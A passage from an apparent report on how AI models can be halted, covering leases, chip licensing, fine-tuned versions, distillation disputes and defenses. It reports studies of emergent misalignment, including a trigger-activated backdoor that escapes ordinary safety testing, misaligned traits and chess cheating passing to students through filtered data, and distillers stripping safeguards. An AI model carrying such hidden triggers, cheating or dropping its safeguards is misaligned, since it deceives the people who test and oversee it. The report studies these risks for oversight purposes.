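A short lease stops a revoked copy sooner, but it makes legitimate users more likely to lose access when the renewal server fails. Suppose each copy renews only when its lease expires, and expiry times are spread evenly. When the developer revokes the leases, copies have half their lease left on average. If the server fails, every copy whose lease expires during the failure stops until the server returns.

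For a lease of *L* hours, revoked copies therefore run for *L*/2 hours on average. A failure lasting *D* hours stops a share *D*/*L* of legitimate users, or all of them if *D* is at least *L*. The time lost per user, averaged over everyone, is *D*²/2*L* for a failure shorter than the lease and *D* − *L*/2 for a longer one. With a six-hour failure, the results are:

| Lease | Average run after revocation | Longest run | Users stopped by the failure | Average time lost per user |
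|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 4% | About 6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All | 5.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | All | Almost 6 hours |

In the first section's example, copies outside the developer's control caused 5 units of harm a day for 30 days after the halt order, a total of 150 units. If all of those copies had 24-hour leases, they would cause about 2.5 units after the order, and with one-hour leases about 0.1. Nearly all the benefit comes from having a lease at all. Shortening it from 24 hours to one prevents little further harm compared with the disruption it causes users in every server failure. The shorter lease would be more useful in an incident that does most of its damage in the first few hours, such as a fast-moving cyberattack.

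The developer can get better results by having copies renew their leases early. If each copy has a seven-hour lease and renews it every hour, it always has between six and seven hours left, so a six-hour failure stops none of them. Revoked copies run for 6.5 hours on average and seven at most. This is better than the 24-hour lease in every column of the table, although the server has to handle 24 times as many renewals.

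Early renewal only reduces the trade-off, because a copy that can run for six hours without contact with the server can also run for six hours after the developer revokes its lease. The developer can shorten this delay for cooperative customers by also sending them a direct order to stop, and rely on the lease expiring for customers who ignore the order.

### Leases on chips

A lease on a model covers only copies that the developer encrypted before handing them over, whereas a lease on a chip would cover whatever runs on it, including models that anyone can download. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes one such chip, which works only with recent permission. But letting a chip lease lapse would stop every model on the chip.

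In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed adding such a lease, which he calls offline licensing, through an update to a chip's firmware (its built-in software). The chip would need three fairly common security features: it must accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the license check, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already had all three. Petrie estimated that chips with these features could support licensing within a year, but the system would remain open to physical attack without changes to the hardware.

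The license itself can limit time or computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a system that meters a chip's use and throttles the chip once it has used up the allowance in its digital license. The meter could measure clock cycles or energy use, and tracking several measures at once would make tampering harder. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body sets the allowance and can deny renewals as risks change. The paper calls this a "controllable pause button" and says that getting manufacturers to include it would probably take regulation or a treaty.

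These limits on computation are designed mainly to prevent large training runs, and they would be a poor way to halt inference. A license worth 30 days of full-speed use would last 300 days on a chip running at a tenth of its capacity. A license with an expiry date would stop the chip on that date, however much it had been used. If the chip only slows down when its license runs out, it can still run the model.

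*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more ambitious design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Its hardware would let AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips without revealing proprietary information. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the design would be open source, and its checks could change as technology and rules change. In principle, such a chip could keep running a hospital's model while blocking a banned one, if it could reliably tell them apart. That would avoid much of the collateral damage of an ordinary chip lease, but such a chip is much harder to build.

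Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a much shorter lease. He told Hall that every data-center chip could require a keep-alive message each minute: "If it doesn't come in from the authorities, then the system does not operate." Chips would stop within a minute of a decision to stop them, and no operator could prevent this by cutting the connection. But under the assumptions above, this lease belongs in the bottom row of the table, where any failure longer than a minute stops everybody.

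### NVIDIA's objection and the possible replies

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with NVIDIA about its H20 chips, which the company designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on August 6 that NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., had denied this in a blog post.

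The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against ever adding such controls. It argued that a kill switch would damage trust in American technology and would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to get at the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the built-in access undermined users' confidence. Reber compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepted optional software that customers control.

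Most of the licensing proposals described above predate the post, but their designs address parts of it. NVIDIA was particularly concerned about controls that work without the user's knowledge. A published license requirement would not be secret, and outsiders could inspect an open-source design for hidden functions. Buyers also already accept some license checks on chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions. However, losing an optional function is much less serious than losing the whole chip, and a buyer who knows about a switch may still not want it.

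The single point of failure is a harder problem. Somebody who stole the key used to sign licenses could forge them and keep banned chips running, a risk that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges. Somebody who disabled the licensing servers could stop legitimate chips as their licenses ran out. The damage would depend heavily on the length of the license. A six-hour failure would stop every chip under Nitzberg's plan, but less than 1 percent of them under 30-day licenses renewed at expiry. Licensors could also require signatures from any three of five separate bodies, so that one stolen key could not forge a license and one failed server would not stop any chips. The objection is therefore strong against a one-minute signal from a single authority but considerably weaker against long licenses from several. With 30-day licenses, however, a revoked chip would keep running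 for another 15 days on average.

NVIDIA's preferred alternative, software that the customer controls, would be enough to stop a model when the customer wants to stop it, but a customer who wants to keep the model running could turn the software off. Stopping a model when its operator is unwilling requires a control that the operator cannot remove, which is the feature NVIDIA objects to.

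## Fine-tuned versions and their dependence on the base model

A business that fine-tunes a hosted model usually doesn't receive the new version as a file. That version stays on the provider's machines and often cannot run without the original model, called the base, so the provider can stop it without a lease or a special chip. But a customer who downloads a complete set of fine-tuned weights can keep running them whatever happens to the base.

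### What a fine-tuning API does

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical fine-tuning service. The customer prepares a file of examples, each pairing a request with the desired answer. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a region, and starts a training job on Google's machines. When the job finishes, the customer receives a name for the new model and an endpoint, an address for sending it requests. The customer can delete the new model, and Google can stop serving it.

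Some services, mostly ones that fine-tune open-weight models, let the customer download the finished weights instead. The training may be identical, but the customer can then run the model on any suitable machine, and the company that trained it cannot switch it off.

### Why an adapter needs its base

Full fine-tuning can change every number in the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Google offers both methods for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs fewer examples, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality.

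Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices, and training changes only those two. Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, which is 0.39 percent as many. At two bytes per number, the original matrix takes up 134 megabytes and its adapter about half a megabyte.

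For an input *x*, the fine-tuned model computes *W′x* = *Wx* + *BAx*. The adapter supplies only the second term, which corrects the base's result. If the base would produce 5.0 at some point in the calculation and the fine-tuned version should produce 5.2, the adapter contributes the 0.2. Without the base, the calculation would continue with 0.2 instead of 5.2. The same kind of error would occur at every other matrix with an adapter, so the output would be useless.

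A different base doesn't solve the problem, because the correction was trained to fit *W*. In Raj_L's *Unable to access my existing fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash model*, a customer asks whether tuning Gemini 2.5 could start from weights tuned on Gemini 2.0. The reply is that the two models may have incompatible designs and that the customer has to run a new training job.

Because adapters are small, a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different customer's adapter to each request. Unloading the base stops all those customers' versions at once. Blocking the base's name at the gateway might not stop any of them, since each version has its own endpoint and the base is still in memory.

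| What training produced | Who holds it | What happens when the provider unloads the base |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Provider | It stops |
| Adapter | Customer | It runs only if the customer can get the base elsewhere |
| Complete weights | Provider | It runs until the provider stops it separately |
| Complete weights | Customer | It runs until the customer stops it |

Anyone who has both the base model and the adapter can add *BA* to *W* once and save the result as a complete model. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they never receive *W*.

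### A fault in the base and a fault in one version

Suppose a provider hosts 2,000 fine-tuned versions of one base model, of which 1,900 are adapters and 100 are complete models. Researchers discover that a certain phrase bypasses the base model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on a few hundred customer-service conversations is unlikely to have removed this fault, so the provider should assume that all 2,000 versions have it. Unloading the base model stops all 1,900 adapters, including any the provider has lost track of, but the 100 complete models keep running until the provider finds and stops each one.

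To find them, the provider needs lineage records, which show what each model was made from. One search may not be enough, because customers can fine-tune an already fine-tuned version. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains how to do this. If 80 of the 100 complete models were made directly from the base and the other 20 were made from one of those 80, a search for models made from the base finds only 80. The provider has to search again for models made from those, and repeat until it finds no more. Model names are little help. Google's customers choose the display name, and Google generates a random one if they don't.

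Suppose the base is sound, but one of the 1,900 adapter versions gives users dangerous medical advice. Unloading the base would stop that version, but it would also stop the 1,899 harmless ones and cut off everyone who uses the base directly. To stop only the harmful version, the provider has to trace the advice to it. This requires a log linking each request to an endpoint, and a record linking each endpoint to a version and its training file.

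Google now offers part of this. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for October 30, 2026 announce a log that the customer has to turn on. It has one entry for every request, recording the model and region but not the prompt or the answer. An investigator with a screenshot of the advice would therefore need to know roughly when the model gave it, and through whose account, to find the matching entry.

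Copies and related versions of a faulty fine-tuned model may remain in use after the model itself is found. A single training job on Google's platform can save several intermediate checkpoints, each with its own endpoint, and since November customers have been able to copy tuned Gemini 3 models to a second region. Someone may also have trained another version from the faulty one, or used the same training examples on a different base model. Lineage records therefore need to identify the training data as well as the parent model.

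### How a version can misbehave when its base does not

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the customer doesn't intend it to. It can also create problems that have little to do with the subject of the training data.

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the fine-tuned version questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

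Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't account for the change. The researchers' explanation, that the model picks up on the intent behind the examples, fits both results, but other explanations might too.

The team also trained a version to write flawed code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. This version gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. A safety test of 20 answers to these questions would have about a 99 percent chance of catching the first version, but less than a 2 percent chance of catching the triggered one unless the tester used the trigger.

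Betley and colleagues returned to the subject in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). They reported the effect in several leading models, with misaligned answers in as many as 50 percent of cases.

The researchers chose the training data to be bad, so these experiments don't indicate how often customers cause such problems by accident. Giving an alarming answer to a short question is also much less serious than causing harm. But the experiments do show that a provider can't establish that a fine-tuned version is safe by testing its base model. Because OpenAI hosted the altered GPT-4o, it could have stopped that version without affecting the original. Alibaba had no similar control over the version the team made from Qwen2.5-Coder, its open-weight model.

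### What happens when a provider retires a base

Providers regularly retire old models, and their retirement rules show how closely customers' fine-tuned versions depend on the base model. OpenAI, AWS (*Model lifecycle*) and Google Cloud (*model versions*) each publish their current rules.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | New fine-tuning of the base | Customers' existing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
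| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized ones | Ends for all self-service customers on January 6, 2027 | Stop on the base's shutdown date |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Ends when the notice period begins | Run through the notice period, then apparently stop |
| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once a newer stable version is out | Closes to new users one month before retirement | Have generally stopped with the base |

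OpenAI has the clearest rule, under which fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop on January 14, 2027 along with the models themselves, three months after OpenAI gave notice. Customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs eight days before the shutdown. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages since May 2026, while Google has been expanding its own and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20.

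The AWS rules apply to models launched since September 7, 2026. AWS removes a retired model from all its regions, and requests to it then fail. AWS doesn't state outright that customized versions fail too, but it urges customers to move them to another model before the base model is retired.

Google's customers have had to piece together whether a fine-tuned model ends with its base. In a 2025 email that dflorez quotes in *Vertex*, Google listed fine-tuned versions of some Gemini models as ending with their bases but left out others. Later, Cristobal reported in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* that Google's console gave a tuned model the same expiry date as its base. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer's 2026 post, describes one Google page with an October retirement date for that model and another with no date. The customer could not tell when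 a tuned version would stop. A provider that is this unclear about a planned retirement may also struggle to tell customers what an emergency halt will affect.

Retirement is a poor guide to how fast an emergency halt could be, because providers make it slow on purpose to give customers time to move. OpenAI reserves the right to go faster for safety or compliance reasons. How complete a retirement is tells us more, and several exceptions leave the base running:

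- OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer.
- Retirement dates can differ between regions. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives September 10, 2026 as the end date for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in most of the listed regions, but November 27 for its Canadian one.
- Another company may host the same base. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI stops its own.

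These arrangements are all reasonable for a routine retirement. In an emergency, the developer would need a complete list of them and would have to end each one. A fine-tuned version at Microsoft doesn't appear in OpenAI's records unless the two companies share records.

This dependence also costs customers money, because when a base model is retired they have to retrain on a new one and test whether the result is as good. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a customer compared tuned versions of two Gemini models at extracting and summarizing text from documents. Accuracy fell from 99 percent on the old base to about 96 percent on its replacement, so the error rate more than tripled. The price of output rose from about $0.40 to $2.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text). This is one company's test on its own documents, and other customers may get better results.

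### Screening, record-keeping and refusing exports

A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' training data, keep a registry of fine-tuned versions, or refuse to let customers download them. Each measure has a different drawback, and only the registry and the download restriction help to stop a version already in use.

Screening can prevent some harmful versions from being created, but it involves inspecting data that customers may consider confidential. It also makes mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and that a screen catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It catches 90 harmful uploads, misses 10 and flags 1,998 harmless ones, so staff or customers have to deal with about 22 false alarms for every harmful upload caught. Screening only the answers in the training data may also be insufficient. In Betley and colleagues'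 experiments, training on flawed code made the model misaligned with one data set but not with the other. The data sets differed in what the user had asked for, so a screen that looked only at the answers could not have told them apart.

A registry is much cheaper. At 10 kilobytes per version, records for a million versions would fit in 10 gigabytes. Most of the cost is in keeping the records accurate when customers copy versions or train new ones from them, and in storing request logs long enough to trace an incident. Those logs reveal something about customers' business even if they leave out prompts and answers. A registry doesn't prevent harm in advance, but without one, a provider that finds a bad version may have to either leave it running or stop every customer's version.

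A provider that refuses exports loses little beyond some sales, and most of the burden falls on customers. They can't keep using a version that works well once the provider retires its base model, move it to a cheaper host, or run it somewhere the provider doesn't operate. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer whose wellness app must keep its data in Canada worried that the replacement models would be available only elsewhere. Google began serving Gemini 3.8 Flash from Canada on November 9, but its notes for tuned versions of that model list only US, EU and global endpoints. A downloaded copy would let a customer run a tuned version in Canada, but only that customer could then stop it.

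A registry is worth having for any provider that hosts customers' versions, because it costs little and makes a narrow stop possible. Screening is worth its false alarms mainly for bases capable of serious harm. Whether refusing exports is worthwhile depends on whether the base is already public. For a closed model, an exported set of complete weights may be the only copy outside the provider's control, so refusing preserves the ability to halt the model. For an open-weight model, refusing achieves very little, because the customer can download the base and fine-tune it on their own machines.

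## Distillation: behaviour copied into another model

A student model made by distillation has its own weights, so it keeps running when its teacher is shut down, whereas an adapter stops when its base model is unloaded. The student often runs on machines that the teacher's developer does not control. Its maker needs only the teacher's outputs, which may be available through an ordinary account.

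### How a student learns from a teacher

For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. In the classic form of distillation, the student's maker runs both models on the same text and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The training minimizes a measure of mismatch called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

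KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ *p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. If the text so far is "For a headache, take", the teacher might give "ibuprofen" 0.6, "aspirin" 0.3 and "nothing" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. From this one position, the student learns that "aspirin" is also a reasonable answer and "nothing" is a poor one.

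Through an API, the student's maker usually sees only the token the teacher picked. If that was "ibuprofen", training makes "ibuprofen" more likely but gives no information about how likely the teacher was to pick "aspirin". Over many samples the teacher will write "aspirin" about three times in ten, so the student can still approach the teacher's probabilities. The average loss on sampled tokens equals the divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so both forms of training have the same target. Training on sampled text takes much more data, however, and rare alternatives may never appear in it.

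In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used strings of numbers to pass a hidden habit to student models in both ways. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step picked up the habit from 90,000 strings. Training on text alone passed it on more weakly, even with 4.5 million strings.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) also tested on-policy distillation. In this method the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores each token, so the training concentrates on what the student already tends to write.

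| Form | What the maker needs | What gets lost | If the teacher stops partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's weights, or an API that returns probabilities | Whatever the chosen texts don't bring out | Training can use saved probabilities |
| Training on sampled text | Ordinary access | Alternatives the teacher didn't write, and any hidden reasoning | Training can use the text already collected |
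| On-policy scoring | The teacher's probability for each token the student writes | Behavior the student rarely produces | Training stops |

The second form can be cheap. Stanford researchers made the Alpaca model by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (Jiang, 2026, *DistillGuard*). Companies also distill their own large models to offer customers smaller and cheaper ones.

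If a developer halts a teacher model while a rival is distilling it, the rival gets no new answers but can still finish training on those it has saved. Any student models already in service keep running, and the developer may not know they exist. To stop a student, the developer would have to find whoever runs it and persuade or compel them to shut it down. If the student's maker has published its weights, thousands of people may be running it.

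### The 2026 disputes

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies used resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. Anthropic linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms.

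By this account, DeepSeek asked Claude in some requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and in others to grade answers against a rubric. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which has a chapter on distillation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting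 its Claude models*, Anthropic now attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't rebut the charge that companies used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

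Both sides agree that distillation is common. The counts of exchanges and accounts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has cited distillation in calling for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, but their advisory has weaknesses. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download.

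The least certain part is how much of the student models' ability came from the teacher models. A count of exchanges doesn't show which ones a company trained on or how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The most important accusation for a halt comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the model Anthropic shut down in June. K3 is an open-weight model, and its release had already set off a policy debate in Washington by early August, when Fedasiuk (2026) wrote about it in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. If the accusation is true, Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down again and every copy of K3 would keep running, including those Moonshot can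 no longer reach.

So far, companies have done more than governments to restrict distillation. In October, Anthropic announced new technical defenses, described at the end of this section. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

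These measures may be slowing the development of new student models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and partly to new US limits on the use of overseas data centers. The two causes are hard to separate. The clearest forecast covers only the loss of computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing.

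### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open-weight models:

1. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and think about it all the time.
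2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

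When the animal was a wolf, wolves appeared in 8.9 percent of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B before the training and in up to 50.4 percent afterward.

The usual explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those numbers most easily by making a similar internal change, which also gives it the teacher's preference for wolves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that suggests the transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would generate different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect.

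A student with a different base can learn the same numbers without making that internal change. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and another open-weight model, OLMo, in tests with three animals in both directions. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. Transfer may not strictly require the same base, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports transfer to models trained from different random seeds.

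Later experiments tested traits unrelated to animals. In each experiment in this table, the teacher and student started from the same base model, and the researchers had filtered the training data to remove any sign of the trait.

| Trait | For comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 0% with a man's name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
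| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% before training | 57.6–71.5% | 83.3% |

The first three rows come from Dubiński and colleagues. They also tried to pass on a skill the student lacked completely, predicting the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. The student partly learned this from the teacher's probabilities, but from text alone it did no better than giving the average answer every time.

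The last row comes from Askin and colleagues, who trained students of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary prompts. When they used math problems instead, the students gave misaligned answers only about 25 to 32 percent of the time. A student may not need to train on the teacher's text to pick up a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait passed to a student trained only on its own answers and the scores a judge model gave them.

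How far these results apply to real products is uncertain. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained adapters, and it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. Even with adapters, the figure for wolves fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent when they left out the standard opening instruction used in training. Both teams whose results appear in the table also trained adapters, so a company that trains every weight of its student might see much less transfer.

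### Would a dangerous disposition survive?

A disposition that shows in the teacher's answers, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes, can pass to any student trained on them, whatever its base model. The student's maker can at least look for such answers and remove them. A disposition that doesn't show in the collected text is much harder to filter out, but current evidence suggests that it passes mainly between models with the same base, and in a weaker form.

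Hidden dispositions are therefore most likely to pass to students closely related to the teacher, such as a new version that the same developer trains from the same base on the old version's outputs. Kimi and Claude come from different companies and presumably have different bases, so a hidden disposition is much less likely to pass between them. Skills do pass between different companies' models, because they show in the answers the student is trained on.

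Safeguards are less likely to carry over to the student. Some, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5, are separate from the model, and the student's developer can remove any refusals from the training data. Anthropic similarly warns in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. It says Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the hacking skills of leading US models.

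Which other models a developer should check after halting one therefore depends on why it was halted. If the reason was a hidden disposition, the developer should first check its own models from the same base, which its lineage records can identify. A dangerous ability might also be present in student models trained by any company, and the developer has no list of those models.

### What each defense stops, and whom it burdens

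A developer usually can't stop a student model once someone has trained it, so most defenses try to keep people from training one. These defenses vary a lot in how much they hurt honest users.

**Rate limits.** Rate limits alone restrict small developers much more than large covert campaigns. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. If Anthropic capped every account at 100 requests a day, an honest researcher with one account would need 520 days to collect a data set the size of Alpaca's. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that network could collect two million answers a day under the same cap.

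Identity checks make each extra account harder to get, which makes rate limits more useful. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudsters were using those routes most. But this means more paperwork for students, independent researchers and new companies, and some of them will have trouble proving who they are.

**Hiding information.** Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities and that OpenAI shows users a summary of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Hiding probabilities doesn't affect most chatbot users, but researchers lose a tool for studying how confident a model is. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for anyone to check how the model reached its answer.

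Jiang tested hidden reasoning and several other changes to a teacher's answers. He trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 answers from the larger Qwen3-14B and measured both the student's scores and what each defense did to the teacher's own answers. Some of the results were:

| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's math score | Student's coding score | Teacher's math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
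| Reword heavily | 69.4% | 90.2% | About 72% |
| Make 30% of them wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | About 60% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | About 68% |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made much difference to the student, and only in math. The 12.6 percent figure probably exaggerates the harm to honest users. Deleting the working from a finished solution should not change the final answer, so the procedure may often have removed or damaged the answer as well. A provider that lets its model reason in full and then hides the reasoning should lose far less accuracy. The student may also have done badly in math partly because it trained on damaged answers. Its steady coding scores are hard to interpret too, because it was already a capable model before distillation.

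**Altered answers.** The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the teacher model's reasoning to make a student model trained on it much less accurate, with almost no loss of accuracy in the teacher. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a change of style that made students worse even after simple paraphrasing. Libon and colleagues caution that such defenses can look stronger in tests than they would be against a determined opponent. A wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing it, which could spoil a research project.

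**Detection.** Providers can look for many accounts sending similar requests about the same narrow skill. Anthropic's October measures combine classifiers with limits on what users can do. Zhou describes one limit that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which people had done to extract reasoning. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. That would slow a campaign considerably, but a patient distiller could still build up a data set.

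The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request even if they get no answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At that rate, a company that sends 100,000 requests could have up to 100 wrongly blocked. The errors probably most often affect people whose work resembles distillation, such as researchers who ask a model thousands of similar questions.

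A provider can watermark its model's output by making the model slightly favor certain tokens, in a pattern that readers won't notice but a statistical test can detect. A faint enough pattern has little effect on honest users. Watermarking doesn't prevent distillation, but it may still help once a student model exists. If the pattern carries over into the student's writing, the teacher's developer has evidence of where the student came from and can take it to whoever runs the student, or to a court.

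Together, these defenses make closed models less useful to people who build small, cheap ones. Jiang notes that providers' terms already prohibit distillation, so a developer who follows them needs permission or a different teacher. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model with a permissive license. The developer can get its full probabilities without an account or a rate limit, and nobody can withdraw the model halfway through the project.

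## Outputs and processes that outlast the model

Halting a model stops it from producing anything new, but even without the model's weights, software can keep serving its earlier answers and programs it started can keep running. A provider that has shut down every copy of a model may therefore still have many stored answers to delete and programs to stop.

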